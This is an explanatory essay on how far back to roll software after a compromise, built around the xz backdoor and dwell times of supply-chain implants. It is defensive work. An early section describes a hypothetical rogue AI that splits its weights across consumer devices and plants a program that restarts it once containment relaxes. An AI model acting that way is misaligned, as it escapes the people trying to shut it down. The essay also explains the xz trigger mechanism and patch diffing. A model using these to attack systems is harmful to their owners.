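# Old software snapshots after a compromise: hidden backdoors against known, unpatched vulnerabilities

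## What an old snapshot protects against and what it leaves open

A software snapshot is a complete copy of a set of software as it stood on one date, called the cutoff date. The set may be a single program with the libraries it needs, or a whole operating system with thousands of components. People keep snapshots for ordinary reasons, such as repeating an old calculation with the same tools. Snapshots become important for security after a serious break-in, when an organisation no longer trusts the software on its machines and wants a version from before the attack.

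A snapshot taken in January contains nothing that an attacker added to the software in March. But it also lacks every fix made since January, and researchers keep finding and publishing accidental flaws in old software. An earlier cutoff date therefore reduces the risk of including malicious code that nobody has found yet, but leaves more published flaws unpatched, which anyone can look up.

### The recovery setting

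Suppose a hospital group learns in October that intruders have had administrator rights on its network, and nobody can tell for how long. The staff don't know which machines the intruders touched or what they left behind, so they decide to wipe everything and reinstall. They can reinstall from archived copies of their software made last month, two years ago or five years ago. A country rebuilding its ministries or its power grid would face the same choice with more software and less time.

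The intruder may also be a hostile AI, one that acts against the people rebuilding, can attack their software, may have tampered with it earlier and may still be active. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off data centres, networks or power, and threat neutralisation, which has to remove the AI before the authorities restore what they cut. Neutralisation could fail without anyone noticing. In his hypothetical example, an AI splits its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across many consumer devices and leaves behind a program that restarts it when it detects signs that containment is being relaxed. A surviving copy could then return to the rebuilt machines and try every flaw in them. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing the network and computing equipment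 outright would give nearly complete confidence, though he doubts anyone would go that far short of a near-existential disaster. The rebuilders would also still need to find software for the new equipment.

Planning for a rogue AI has focused more on stopping the system than on choosing which software to restore afterwards. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and special-purpose AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or starve it of computing power. He found none of them likely to be reliable, and noted that an internet shutdown would at best contain the AI without eradicating it. He deliberately limited the paper to fast measures with global reach, so advice on reinstalling computers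 would probably fall outside its scope. Other RAND work has a similar emphasis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists gaps in detection, escalation and containment, while *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants advised the US government on its response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Gruetzemacher discusses recovery, but mainly of supply chains, power and government. Most of the useful evidence on which software to restore comes from ordinary computer security and from attacks by humans.

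### How software reaches a machine, and where a backdoor can enter

Most programs begin as source code, which is text that people can read and write. A project's maintainers keep this text in a repository, which records each change, and decide which changes to accept. A build machine translates the source into binary code, which a processor can run but people can read only with great effort. The publisher bundles the result into a package, adds a cryptographic signature and puts it on download servers. The user's computer fetches the package, checks the signature and installs it, often automatically as an update. Most packages also need other packages (their dependencies), each with its own maintainers and build machines, so installing one package means trusting many strangers.

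A backdoor is malicious code that someone has planted deliberately, typically to gain hidden access. While it is present and nobody has discovered it, it is a latent backdoor, or implant. Attackers have got in at nearly every step of the chain, as the cases in SLSA's *Supply chain threats* illustrate (SLSA is a set of security requirements for the production of software):

- A contractor with legitimate access to the source code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency service, added a change that redirected money to the contractor.
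- Intruders broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes.
- At SolarWinds, which sells network management software, attackers compromised the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build.
- An attacker with leaked credentials uploaded a malicious file directly to the place from which customers of Codecov, a tool for software testing, downloaded it.
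- In the event-stream case, the attacker controlled an inconspicuous dependency and published a malicious binary with no matching change in the source.

A signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed a file. If malicious code entered before the signing, the signature covers that code too. The update channel can therefore deliver implants as well as fixes, and a cutoff date blocks both.

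The point of entry also affects what is worth archiving. After an attack on a build machine, the source code from that date may be clean, and the rebuilder can recompile it on a machine they trust, but the binary packages from that date are useless. After an attack on the source, neither copy helps. Some cases are mixed. In xz, a widely used compression library, a trusted maintainer hid a backdoor in release files that differed from the public repository, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

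All of this assumes that the snapshot has not changed since it was made. An attacker who can write to the archive can put a new implant into an old copy and keep the old date. The rebuilder needs independent evidence that the copy is unaltered, such as storage on media that nobody can overwrite, or checksums (short fingerprints that change if a file changes) stored where the attacker could not reach them.

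### How an accidental flaw becomes public

The other danger in a snapshot comes from mistakes in its code. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) define a vulnerability, roughly, as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A working attack on a vulnerability is called an exploit. A typical example of a vulnerability is a program that copies incoming data into a fixed space in memory without checking that it will fit. Someone who sends too much data can overwrite neighbouring memory and, with skill, make the computer run commands of their choosing.

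CERT/CC, a coordination centre that has handled reports of such flaws since 1988, describes six phases from discovery to repair. A researcher discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor or a coordinator. An analyst checks the report and ranks its urgency. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, usually a patch. Then the public learns of the flaw and the remedy, and users apply the remedy to their systems. During this process the flaw normally receives a CVE number, a shared identifier that many vendors assign for their own products. Disclosure policies commonly include an embargo, a period in which those involved keep the flaw secret while the vendor prepares the fix.

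A known vulnerability is an accidental flaw that someone has publicly disclosed, usually under a CVE number. An undisclosed vulnerability is an accidental flaw that is not publicly known, even if an attacker has already found it. The boundary is not always sharp. *PoCEvolve* (2026) reports that a fix and its announcement rarely come at the same time, and in open-source projects the fix may be in the public repository while users don't know they need it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study at the AI company Anthropic, found a median wait of 19 days between the public fix and the release containing it for the Firefox browser fixes it examined.

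Attackers can work backwards from a fix. In the memory example, the patch might be two lines that reject data above a certain length. An attacker compares the old version with the new one, sees the added check and infers that the old version accepts data of any length there. The attacker then has to find an input that reaches that code and turn the resulting crash into control of the program. This technique, called patch diffing, also applies to binary code but takes more work. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) describes an AI agent that received the old and new binaries of Linux packages but no source code or description of the flaw. The agent located the repaired flaw in 10 of 20 security updates and correctly dismissed all five control pairs.

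Patch diffing used to be slow specialist work. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In their tests, an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, the first in just under an hour. The exploits targeted the browser's JavaScript engine running on its own, so they were not complete attacks on a user's computer. Still, anyone running an old snapshot has to assume that an attacker can search every fix published since the cutoff date for vulnerabilities to exploit, even if the fix was meant for a later version.

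A fix can also lead attackers to flaws it does not repair. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Chinese state attackers began exploiting an unpatched flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software, days after Microsoft announced a patch for a similar one. The paper predicts more such attacks on large legacy applications that receive few updates, and an old snapshot may well contain several of these applications.

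### Four groups of flaws in one copy

With deliberate and accidental flaws side by side, and some of each public, the contents of a snapshot fall into four groups.

| Group | Who knows about it | What the rebuilder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors since discovered | Anyone who follows security reports | Remove the package or use a version from before the planting |
| Latent backdoors | Whoever planted them | Pick an earlier cutoff date, or limit what any program can reach |
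| Known vulnerabilities | Anyone, including every attacker | Patch the flaw, switch off the affected feature or block access to it |
| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | Nobody, or a few researchers or attackers | Limit what any program can reach |

Given enough work, the rebuilder can name and locate every discovered backdoor and every known vulnerability. Discovered backdoors are the easy case. Latent backdoors and known vulnerabilities differ in who can exploit them. A latent backdoor usually serves only the party that planted it, but if that party is also behind the compromise, a single surviving backdoor may undo the whole rebuild. Anyone who can reach the machine can exploit a known vulnerability, but the rebuilder can also repair it.

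The CVE list contains some discovered backdoors among a great many honest mistakes, so searching it does not separate accident from malice. The CVE Program's rules allow, but do not require, a number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious, and the xz backdoor has one.

Attackers also exploit some vulnerabilities before they are publicly disclosed. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, a report by the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, and reported that attackers had used 28.96% of known exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day of CVE publication. These figures come from the firm's own data, and the percentage does not account for the much larger number of vulnerabilities that nobody ever exploits.

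### What ageing does to a frozen copy

A stored snapshot gains no new flaws as it ages, because its bytes stay the same. But each year more of its accidental flaws go from undisclosed to known, and backdoors that were latent on the cutoff date may be discovered. The CVE Program takes a similar view of old products, since its rules forbid treating the end of a product's support as a vulnerability in itself.

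Under the same rules, however, changes in the outside world can create new vulnerabilities in an unchanged copy. For example, faster computers can make an old encryption method breakable even if it was sound on the cutoff date.

A five-year-old copy does not necessarily contain more flaws than the current version. The current version lacks the flaws that programmers have since fixed, but it includes any mistakes introduced in five years of new code. The old copy does contain more flaws that an attacker can look up, and those matter most to most attackers. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that publishing vulnerabilities can give attackers an advantage when the people running the software have no way to remedy them. Someone who runs a frozen copy without fixes has put themselves in that position. Whether a flaw has been published would matter less to a hostile AI that could find flaws by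 itself.

An older snapshot is less likely to contain a hidden backdoor, for two reasons. It excludes anything planted after its cutoff date, and its code has been in public use longer, so people have had more chances to notice something wrong. The importance of the second reason depends on the dwell time, which is the time between the planting of a backdoor and its discovery. If most backdoors were found within weeks, a copy a few months old would protect nearly as well as one from five years ago, with far fewer known vulnerabilities. But if many went unnoticed for years, the hospital's two-year-old copy might be little better than last month's.

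### The choices open to the rebuilder

The rebuilder can install the old copy as it is. This keeps out everything that entered the software after the cutoff date but leaves every known vulnerability in place, so it makes most sense where attackers will have trouble reaching the machine.

The rebuilder can also use selective patching, which means adding chosen later fixes to the old snapshot without taking the later versions whole. A fix written for a newer version often does not fit the older code, so a programmer has to adapt it; the adapted fix is called a backport. A person can read a fix of a few lines in full, which nobody could do with five years of accumulated changes. But the fix is still code from after the cutoff date, perhaps from a project that the attacker has infiltrated, and the programmer adapting it can make new mistakes.

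The rebuilder can instead install the current version, which has the fewest known vulnerabilities but includes any latent backdoors added up to the present. A cooldown, under which the organisation installs a new release only after it has been public for a set number of days, gives others time to find a backdoor first. It helps only against backdoors with a dwell time shorter than the wait, and the machine goes without the release's fixes during those days.

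## A documented case: how far back to roll the xz compression library

In late March 2024, Linux distributions that had adopted the newest version of the xz compression library learned that it contained a backdoor. (A distribution, such as Debian, Fedora or Ubuntu, assembles thousands of programs into a complete operating system.) The distributions had to decide within hours how far back to roll the library, without knowing what else the attacker had done. The library's original maintainer has since checked the attacker's work change by change, and researchers have kept finding accidental flaws in xz, so the candidate versions can now be compared with hindsight.

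### Two years of useful work, then a backdoor

Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby project. In October 2021 a person or group using the name Jia Tan sent the project the first of a series of harmless patches. In spring 2022 other accounts began to complain on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and pressed him to hand over control. These accounts were probably fakes, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, since many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan had commit access, the right to change the repository directly.

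Accounts of Jia Tan's first release differ. In the timeline, Jia Tan tags and builds version 5.4.2 in March 2023. According to Collin's later review on the website of his project, Tukaani, Jia Tan signed only the 5.4.2 tag, which marks the code in the repository that belongs to the release. Collin made the tarball, the compressed archive of source code that distributions download and compile. Jia Tan's own tarballs in the 5.4 series begin with 5.4.3. Who made each tarball matters for a rollback because the attacker later hid the backdoor's trigger in one.

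On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the malicious code to the repository, disguised as test data. Compression projects keep many odd and deliberately broken files for testing, and nobody reads them closely. The malicious files did nothing on their own. The next day Jia Tan built the tarball for version 5.6.0 and included a modified build script that was not in the repository. When a distribution compiled xz from the tarball, the script checked whether it was running on a suitable Linux machine as part of a Debian or Red Hat style package build. If so, it unpacked the hidden code and put it into the library.

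The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on Linux servers. Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions modify sshd to work with systemd, which starts and supervises services. Systemd's library loaded xz into sshd, which does not otherwise use it. The backdoor then replaced a function that sshd calls when it checks a login key, which let the attacker run any command on the server without logging in.

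The first version of the backdoor caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that programmers use to find memory mistakes, so on 9 March Jia Tan released 5.6.1 with a repaired backdoor. In the request for Ubuntu to adopt it, Launchpad's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, Jia Tan describes 5.6.1 as a "bugfix only release" that stops a Valgrind warning. The project's release notes, XZ Utils (2026), now list 5.6.1 as having fixed bugs in the backdoor, so the description was accurate in a sense. Anyone choosing updates by their descriptions could easily have installed it.

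Andres Freund, a developer who by his own account is not a security researcher, noticed over several weeks that remote logins on a development version of Debian used a lot of processor time. Patrakov (2024) reproduces his message and measurements in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. A login attempt took 0.8 seconds with the new library, up from 0.3 seconds. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then found the problem in xz itself. He warned Debian and a private list of distribution security teams on 28 March, and the public on 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0.

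### What the distributions went back to

Debian keeps several editions in parallel. New packages enter "unstable", move to "testing", and eventually form a "stable" release, which changes little for years. The backdoored versions had been in unstable since 26 February and in testing since 5 March. Stable still had xz 5.4.1, so people running it had nothing to roll back.

On 28 March, before the public announcement, Debian's security team replaced 5.6.1 in unstable with 5.4.5, the version that unstable had carried before 5.6.0 (Debian, 2025). Package managers normally move only to higher version numbers, so the team called the replacement "5.6.1+really5.4.5", which machines accepted as an upgrade.

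The developers still considered the question open. In the discussion that became Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, one pointed out that Gentoo, another distribution, had gone back to 5.4.2. A second replied that Debian should perhaps do the same. He called the return to 5.4.5 an emergency measure, aimed at the versions in which the payload was known to run. Nobody yet knew everything the payload did, or whether the attacker had introduced further steps earlier. Participants also mentioned 5.4.1, because Debian's stable release already used it.

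The possible cutoffs rest on different guesses about the attacker:

- 5.4.5 is old enough if Jia Tan did nothing harmful before 5.6.0. Jia Tan built this tarball, so the rebuilder has to trust it.
- 5.4.2 has a tarball that Collin made, which rules out a trick like the one in 5.6.0. It still includes more than two months of changes that Jia Tan could commit directly.
- 5.4.1 is the last release that Collin both tagged and built before the attack. It came out on 11 January 2023, only twelve days after Jia Tan's first known batch of direct commits, but it also contains earlier patches that Collin had accepted.
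- 5.2.5 predates Jia Tan's first patch, so it is safe from this attacker whatever the attacker did.

The worry about earlier steps was reasonable. In June 2023 another account, Hans Jansen, had contributed a way for xz to choose the fastest version of a function at start-up, and the backdoor later used this mechanism to get control. The same account urged Debian to adopt 5.6.1 in March 2024. The mechanism may have been added without malicious intent, and it first appeared in 5.6.0, so 5.4.5 was unaffected. But the people choosing a version on 28 March could not have been sure that 5.4.5 was unaffected.

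Debian did not roll back further than 5.4.5. Unstable stayed on that version until 15 June 2024, when it moved to 5.6.2, a cleaned release that Collin had published on 29 May. Ubuntu has kept the emergency version, which somebody chose in a few hours, much longer. *USN-8362-1*, an Ubuntu security notice for a flaw disclosed in 2026, still lists "5.6.1+really5.4.5" as the basis of the package in Ubuntu 24.04.

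Replacing the package did not show whether the backdoor had already done other damage. The day after Debian's rollback, Allbery noted in *xz backdoor* that many kinds of programs load the xz library, including Debian's own package installer, and that many Debian developers run unstable or testing on their machines. If the code had also stolen cryptographic keys or planted other backdoors, Debian would have had far more to clean up. On 30 March Debian stopped building packages and reinstalled its build machines from the stable release. It thus chose a recent cutoff for the library and an older one for the build machines.

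Arch Linux kept version 5.6.1 but compiled it from the repository instead of the tarball. This removed the trigger and left the malicious files inert in the source. This fix depended on a correct diagnosis, since a backdoor in the ordinary source code would have survived it. GitHub had disabled the repository, but Patrakov found a mirror elsewhere and confirmed that its contents matched the checksum in Arch's build instructions. A rebuilder who relies on the original host for old source code may find it unavailable after a compromise.

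Rolling back also caused a compatibility problem. A program compiled against xz 5.6.0 may call functions that 5.4.5 doesn't have. Such a program requires version 5.6.0 or later, and a package labelled "5.6.1+really5.4.5" appears to meet that requirement. In July 2024 Debian raised the required version to 5.6.2. Combining an old library with newer programs is likely to cause this kind of problem, and more likely the older the library is.

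### The candidate versions with hindsight

Four accidental flaws are enough to compare the candidates on Linux.

CVE-2022-1271 is a vulnerability in xzgrep, a script that searches inside compressed files. Someone who gives a file a specially crafted name can make the script write to other files. Debian fixed this in its 5.2.5 package in April 2022.

CVE-2025-31115 is a bug in xz's multithreaded decoder, which decompresses a file using several processor threads at once. Invalid input can at least crash the program, and can make it use memory it has already released. Collin (2025), in *Fix CVE-2025-31115 in XZ Utils 5.3.3alpha to 5.8.0*, traced the bug to the first version of the decoder committed to the repository.

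CVE-2026-34743 can make xz reserve too little memory when a program adds entries to an empty index. It affects every version from 5.0.0 to 5.8.2.

The most recent of the four had no CVE number when Collin (2026) announced it in *XZ Utils 5.8.4 and a security fix*. If a program runs out of memory while preparing to decompress a file and then reuses the same decoder for another file, xz can write to an invalid memory address. Version 5.8.3 and all earlier versions have this flaw.

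The table describes each version as the project published it, without the fixes that Debian and others have added to their own packages. "Yes" means the version has the problem.

| Version | Date | Jia Tan's involvement | Backdoor | CVE-2022-1271 | CVE-2025-31115 | CVE-2026-34743 | Flaw fixed in 5.8.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5 | 2020 | None | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5.4.1 | January 2023 | Some changes; Collin made the tarball | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
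| 5.4.5 | November 2023 | Many changes; Jia Tan made the tarball | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5.6.1 | March 2024 | Many changes; Jia Tan made the tarball | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5.8.0 | March 2025 | Earlier changes kept after review | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5.8.5 | Late 2026 | Earlier changes kept after review | No | No | No | No | No |

The oldest copy is not affected by CVE-2025-31115 because it has no multithreaded decoder, but it has the other three flaws. Versions 5.4.1, 5.4.5 and 5.8.0 also have three of the four. Five years of development between 5.2.5 and 5.8.0 changed which of these flaws a user would get, but not how many. Newer code also introduced flaws that are not in the table. According to Collin, 5.8.4 also fixed a memory error in the xz command that first appeared in the 5.7.1 test version, so 5.8.0 has it but the older candidates do not.

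Four flaws in one library are too few to show that age makes no difference in general, and the count depends on which flaws you include. Someone rebuilding on Windows would have to add CVE-2024-47611 to the count, a flaw that doesn't affect Linux and that the project fixed in 5.6.3.

Someone choosing in March 2024 would have seen a different comparison, because only one of the four flaws, CVE-2022-1271, was public then. Versions 5.4.1 and 5.4.5 had no publicly known flaws, while 5.2.5 had one, for which a fix existed. Rolling back by a year therefore added almost no exposure to known vulnerabilities at the time. The exposure grew later for anyone who left 5.4.1 unpatched, as the other three flaws became public in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026. On 4 December 2026, Debian's *xz-utils* package tracker page showed three more security issues, without descriptions, in the packages built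 from 5.4.1, 5.8.1 and 5.8.4. It showed none for 5.8.5, which had arrived the day before, so that release probably fixes them.

Counting the flaws also ignores that some are more serious than others. In the advisory for CVE-2026-34743 on the Tukaani site, Collin explains that probably no real application is exposed, because a program would have to combine rarely used functions in an order that usually serves no purpose. But SUSE, which publishes another Linux distribution, scored the flaw at 7.4 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 5.3. The flaw had been there since version 5.0.0, which Debian packaged in 2010, and an AI agent from the security firm Cantina found it about fifteen years later.

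The four accidental flaws are all far less serious than the backdoor, which let its owner take over servers directly. The flaws only matter if somebody processes a crafted file or uses the library in an unusual way. In March 2024, any of the older candidate versions was clearly better than staying on 5.6.1. Choosing among them was harder, and depended on whether Jia Tan's earlier work was free of malicious code.

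### Collin's review of his co-maintainer

Collin tried to answer that question himself by reviewing the changes month by month, from December 2022, when Jia Tan began committing directly, to March 2024. He published a first draft of the review on 15 April 2024 and version 1.0 on 29 May, according to his statement on the incident, Tukaani (2024).

Collin wrote only "OK" or a brief remark next to most changes. He found ordinary programming mistakes in some, such as a copying error or a memory leak in a test, and thought others were sound but more complicated than necessary. A few looked alarming but turned out to be fine, such as a faster decompression routine that Jia Tan had drafted in 2023 and that Collin, after small edits, committed in Jia Tan's name in February 2024. The routine checks only once per round whether at least 21 bytes of input remain, although one round can reach the byte-reading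 step up to 48 times. Collin, who had asked for the routine, explained that the step cannot need a new byte every time, and said that calculation and experiments had both confirmed this.

The few malicious changes came late. Collin dated the first preparation for the backdoor to January 2024, the hidden files to February and their updates to March. Purging the files from the repository's history would have required dropping eight commits. The project decided to keep the history as it was and delete the files in the next release.

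He also found an act of sabotage separate from the sshd backdoor. The xz command can use Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files, which limits what an attacker gains by taking over the program. One of xz's build systems checks whether the machine supports Landlock by trying to compile a small test program. Somebody had put a full stop at the start of a line in that test program, so it could never compile, and that build system always left Landlock out, even on machines that supported it. It is unclear what the attacker wanted from this.

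Collin then compared the tarballs that Jia Tan had made, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, with the repository and found no malicious content. The only files that differed were ones that the release process updates or generates, such as translations and the change log. These tarballs include 5.4.5, the version Debian chose in the emergency. Before its release, Collin had noticed that its files carried the wrong ownership and permission data. Jia Tan would not admit to this obvious mistake, so Collin compared the tarball with one he had built himself, found no other difference and let the release go ahead.

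This is good evidence that Debian's choice was safe, and that choice let the project keep two years of mostly useful work. It does not prove that nothing else is hidden there. Collin didn't review the directory that configures the project's automated tests on GitHub. He examined source code, so his findings don't cover the binary packages that distributions compiled from it or the machines that compiled them. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected with better Git and Debian* also skips binaries, because auditing them is extremely complicated, and assumes that Debian's build machines are trustworthy.

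Intent is harder to review, because a reviewer can see what a change does but has to guess why someone made it. The hidden files and the stray full stop are hard to explain innocently, but a missing check on the size of some input could easily be an honest mistake, so an attacker who wanted to leave a way in could choose exactly that. Collin found various small bugs in Jia Tan's code and treated them as honest mistakes. He was probably right, though he could not have known that from the code alone.

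Subtle mistakes can also get past people who know the code very well. CVE-2025-31115 had been in the multithreaded decoder since 2022 when another researcher reported it in 2025. James (2025), in *XZ Utils*, stressed that Jia Tan had not introduced it, so it fell outside what Collin was looking for. The project's automated tests missed it because nobody had written one for that decoder. If Jia Tan had planted a flaw of this kind, the review might not have caught it. The full stop had already escaped notice once. The timeline lists Collin as the person who committed that change and suggests that he overlooked the typo.

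Few rebuilders could repeat this review. Collin knew the library better than anyone, and he still needed about two months to go through about fifteen months of changes. He often relied on memory, noting that he had requested a change or discussed it with Jia Tan in a chat. An outsider would have had only the code and the commit messages, and would have had to review thousands of packages to cover a full operating system.

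### Why this case cannot give a rate

The 34 days between release and exposure are a poor guide to how long backdoors last in open-source software, because the discovery depended on several accidents. Freund happened to be running a development version and to care about a half-second delay. He has said that he looked because the backdoor was slow to search through tables in memory, so a more efficient backdoor would have given him much less to notice.

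Chance may also have affected the attacker's schedule. On 29 February a developer proposed a change to systemd that would have stopped it from loading xz in this way, which the project accepted on 5 March. Once distributions adopted the new systemd, the backdoor would have lost its route into sshd. One commentator has speculated that the attacker heard about the change early and rushed, which might account for the bugs. If Freund had not found the backdoor, it might have stayed in the library for years with no visible effect. It would then count as a very long dwell time, or never appear in the statistics.

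Even without these doubts, a single case is very weak evidence of how long backdoors typically go undetected. If people discover backdoors at a constant rate, dwell times follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean. A single dwell time of 34 days is then compatible, at 95% confidence, with a mean anywhere from about 9 days to about 3.7 years. A cutoff three months back would be ample if the mean were 9 days but nearly useless if it were 3.7 years. A difference of a few days can also matter, since an organisation with a 30-day cooldown would have installed 5.6.0 on 25 March, four days before the public warning.

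The starting point of the count also depends on what the rebuilder trusts. A rebuilder who trusts everything before the first malicious release can count from 5.6.0, which came out 34 days before the public warning. One who rejects all of the attacker's work needs to count from Jia Tan's first patch, 29 months before the warning. The xz case can't be used to estimate how many other projects contain a backdoor, because nobody knows how many similar attempts have gone unnoticed. Estimating typical dwell times takes many discovered cases, and even those leave out the backdoors that nobody has found.

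## Field evidence on backdoors: how long they stay hidden

Discovered backdoors have stayed hidden for between two hours and more than three years. Most of the short-lived ones stole passwords or money from everyone who installed them, so people noticed quickly. The long-lived ones targeted few victims or were in software that few people monitored. Moving a cutoff date back by a week would exclude most of the malicious releases in recent lists of attacks. Moving it back another month or year would exclude far fewer additional releases, and nobody knows how many backdoors would remain.

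### Dwell times in known cases

Many recent backdoors arrived through package registries, the public servers from which programmers download components. Two of the main ones are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Anyone with a maintainer's login can publish a new version of a package, and users can install it seconds later.

In September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. The code replaced cryptocurrency addresses in any browser application that loaded it. The versions were live for roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* dates the malicious release of Nx, a set of build tools, to 22:32 UTC on 26 August 2025 and the first warning to npm to 02:44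 the next morning, about four hours later. People found the malicious versions of axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week, about three hours after release, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026). Willison was writing about the attack on LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models, the same day it happened, in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026).

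Other backdoors lasted much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) describes two packages that stayed up for a year or more. It also mentions a malicious version of CCleaner, a Windows maintenance program, that users downloaded about 2.3 million times. The consultancy Xebia dates the event-stream attack to September 2018, two months before anyone raised an issue.

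The table counts from the release of the malicious version to its discovery or, where only that date is available, to the public report.

| Software | Malicious release | Discovery or report | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others | September 2025 | September 2025 | About 2 hours |
| axios | 31 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | About 3 hours |
| Nx | 26 August 2025 | 27 August 2025 | About 4 hours |
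| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | Less than a day |
| xz | 24 February 2024 | 29 March 2024 | 34 days |
| CCleaner | 2017 | 2017 | More than a month |
| event-stream | September 2018 | Late 2018 | About 2 months |
| SolarWinds Orion | March 2020 | December 2020 | About 9 months |
| jeilyfish | 11 December 2018 | 12 December 2019 | 366 days |
| rpc-websocket | Not stated | Not stated | 1,216 days |

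If somebody had rebuilt just before each discovery, a cutoff three days back would have excluded the first four backdoors in the table, and a cutoff 30 days back would have excluded the same four. A three-month cutoff would also have excluded xz, CCleaner and event-stream. A one-year cutoff would have excluded Orion as well, with jeilyfish right at the limit. Excluding rpc-websocket would have required a cutoff of more than three years. These counts are not probabilities, because the table contains only cases that became well known or that researchers happened to date.

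For Orion, SolarWinds' network management program, the starting date depends on what the rebuilder trusts, as it did for xz. SolarWinds reported in *an investigative update of the cyberattack* that the intruders practised inserting code in October 2019 and put the real backdoor into versions released between March and June 2020. The security firm FireEye discovered it in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own company, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, dates the public report to 13 December.

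But the intruders had arrived long before the backdoor. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that in January 2021 SolarWinds dated the first compromise of its development environment to 4 September 2019. After further investigation, SolarWinds concluded that the intruders had been in its systems since about January 2019 or earlier, at least nine months before the October test. A copy of Orion from February 2020 would be free of this backdoor. To avoid every version built while the intruders had access, a customer would have to go back to 2018 or earlier, and SolarWinds could not say exactly when the access began. The intruders had not changed the source code, so SolarWinds could have recompiled a recent version on a clean machine, but customers had only the binaries.

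### Quick thefts and patient implants

Dwell times probably differ mostly because the attackers had different goals. Someone stealing credentials profits as soon as a victim installs the package, and so wants as many victims as possible in the first hours, even if the malicious release is removed by evening. Someone who wants lasting access to particular networks has a reason to leave everyone else alone. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions of Orion, but that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them.

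Quick thefts have become common. StepSecurity, which sells protection against software supply-chain attacks, says it confirmed roughly one such attack a month until February 2026, then 13 in March and 6 to 10 in each of the next four months. Some attacks spread by themselves, such as the two Shai-Hulud worms of 2025, which stole maintainers' credentials and used them to publish more infected packages. Datadog counts over 1,300 npm packages compromised by the two worms and the Nx attack.

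Discovering a malicious package quickly stops it from spreading but may not end the attack. The attackers still have the credentials it stole, and can use them later to plant malicious code that is harder to detect elsewhere. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM had already used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a security scanner, in the same campaign. An organisation that had a malicious package installed for four hours may need to distrust its other software for much longer.

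Lists of attacks also give a misleading idea of what a snapshot is likely to contain, because a backdoor that lasts longer is present on more of the possible cutoff dates. If there are nine quick attacks a month and each malicious release stays up for four hours, some malicious release is live for about 432 hours a year, or 5% of the time. If attackers also plant one patient backdoor every five years and each stays hidden for two years, one is present 40% of the time. The rate for patient backdoors is invented, but under these assumptions a snapshot from a random date is about eight times as likely to include a patient backdoor as a quick attack, even though quick attacks are 540 times as frequent. The rebuilder can also look up the quick attacks, since people will have reported them by the time of the rebuild.

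### An earlier measurement

Ohm and colleagues measured how long malicious packages stayed available between 2015 and 2019. They searched vulnerability databases, security advisories and research blogs, and identified 469 malicious packages on the registries for JavaScript, Python, Ruby and Java. They could still find the code for 174 of these. They counted the days from each package's upload to its public advisory. The mean was 209 days and the median was 67.

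If people found malicious packages at a constant rate, as in the exponential model used for xz above, the median would be about 145 days, given the mean of 209. The actual median is less than half of that, because many packages were found fairly soon and a few lasted for years. A package that has already survived a few months is therefore probably hard to find, and a smaller share of the remaining packages will be found in another month than was found in the first.

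The older collection and the recent lists cover mostly different kinds of attack, so comparing the 67 days with the few hours for axios doesn't show that detection has become hundreds of times faster. In the older collection, 61% of the packages had names that imitated real ones, to catch people who mistyped. Few people may have installed them, so few could notice anything. The recent lists consist mostly of attacks on very popular packages. Detection has probably also improved, as Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages* (2026) claims, though Semgrep sells security tools.

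The 174 packages are also far from independent. Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of them belonged to 21 clusters, whose packages shared malicious code or depended on each other, so one attacker's methods could affect many of the dwell times. Registries usually delete malicious packages, so the researchers had to recover them from mirrors and archives. Packages that stayed up longer were more likely to be mirrored, which may have raised the average dwell time.

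### Cooldowns: a cutoff date a few days back

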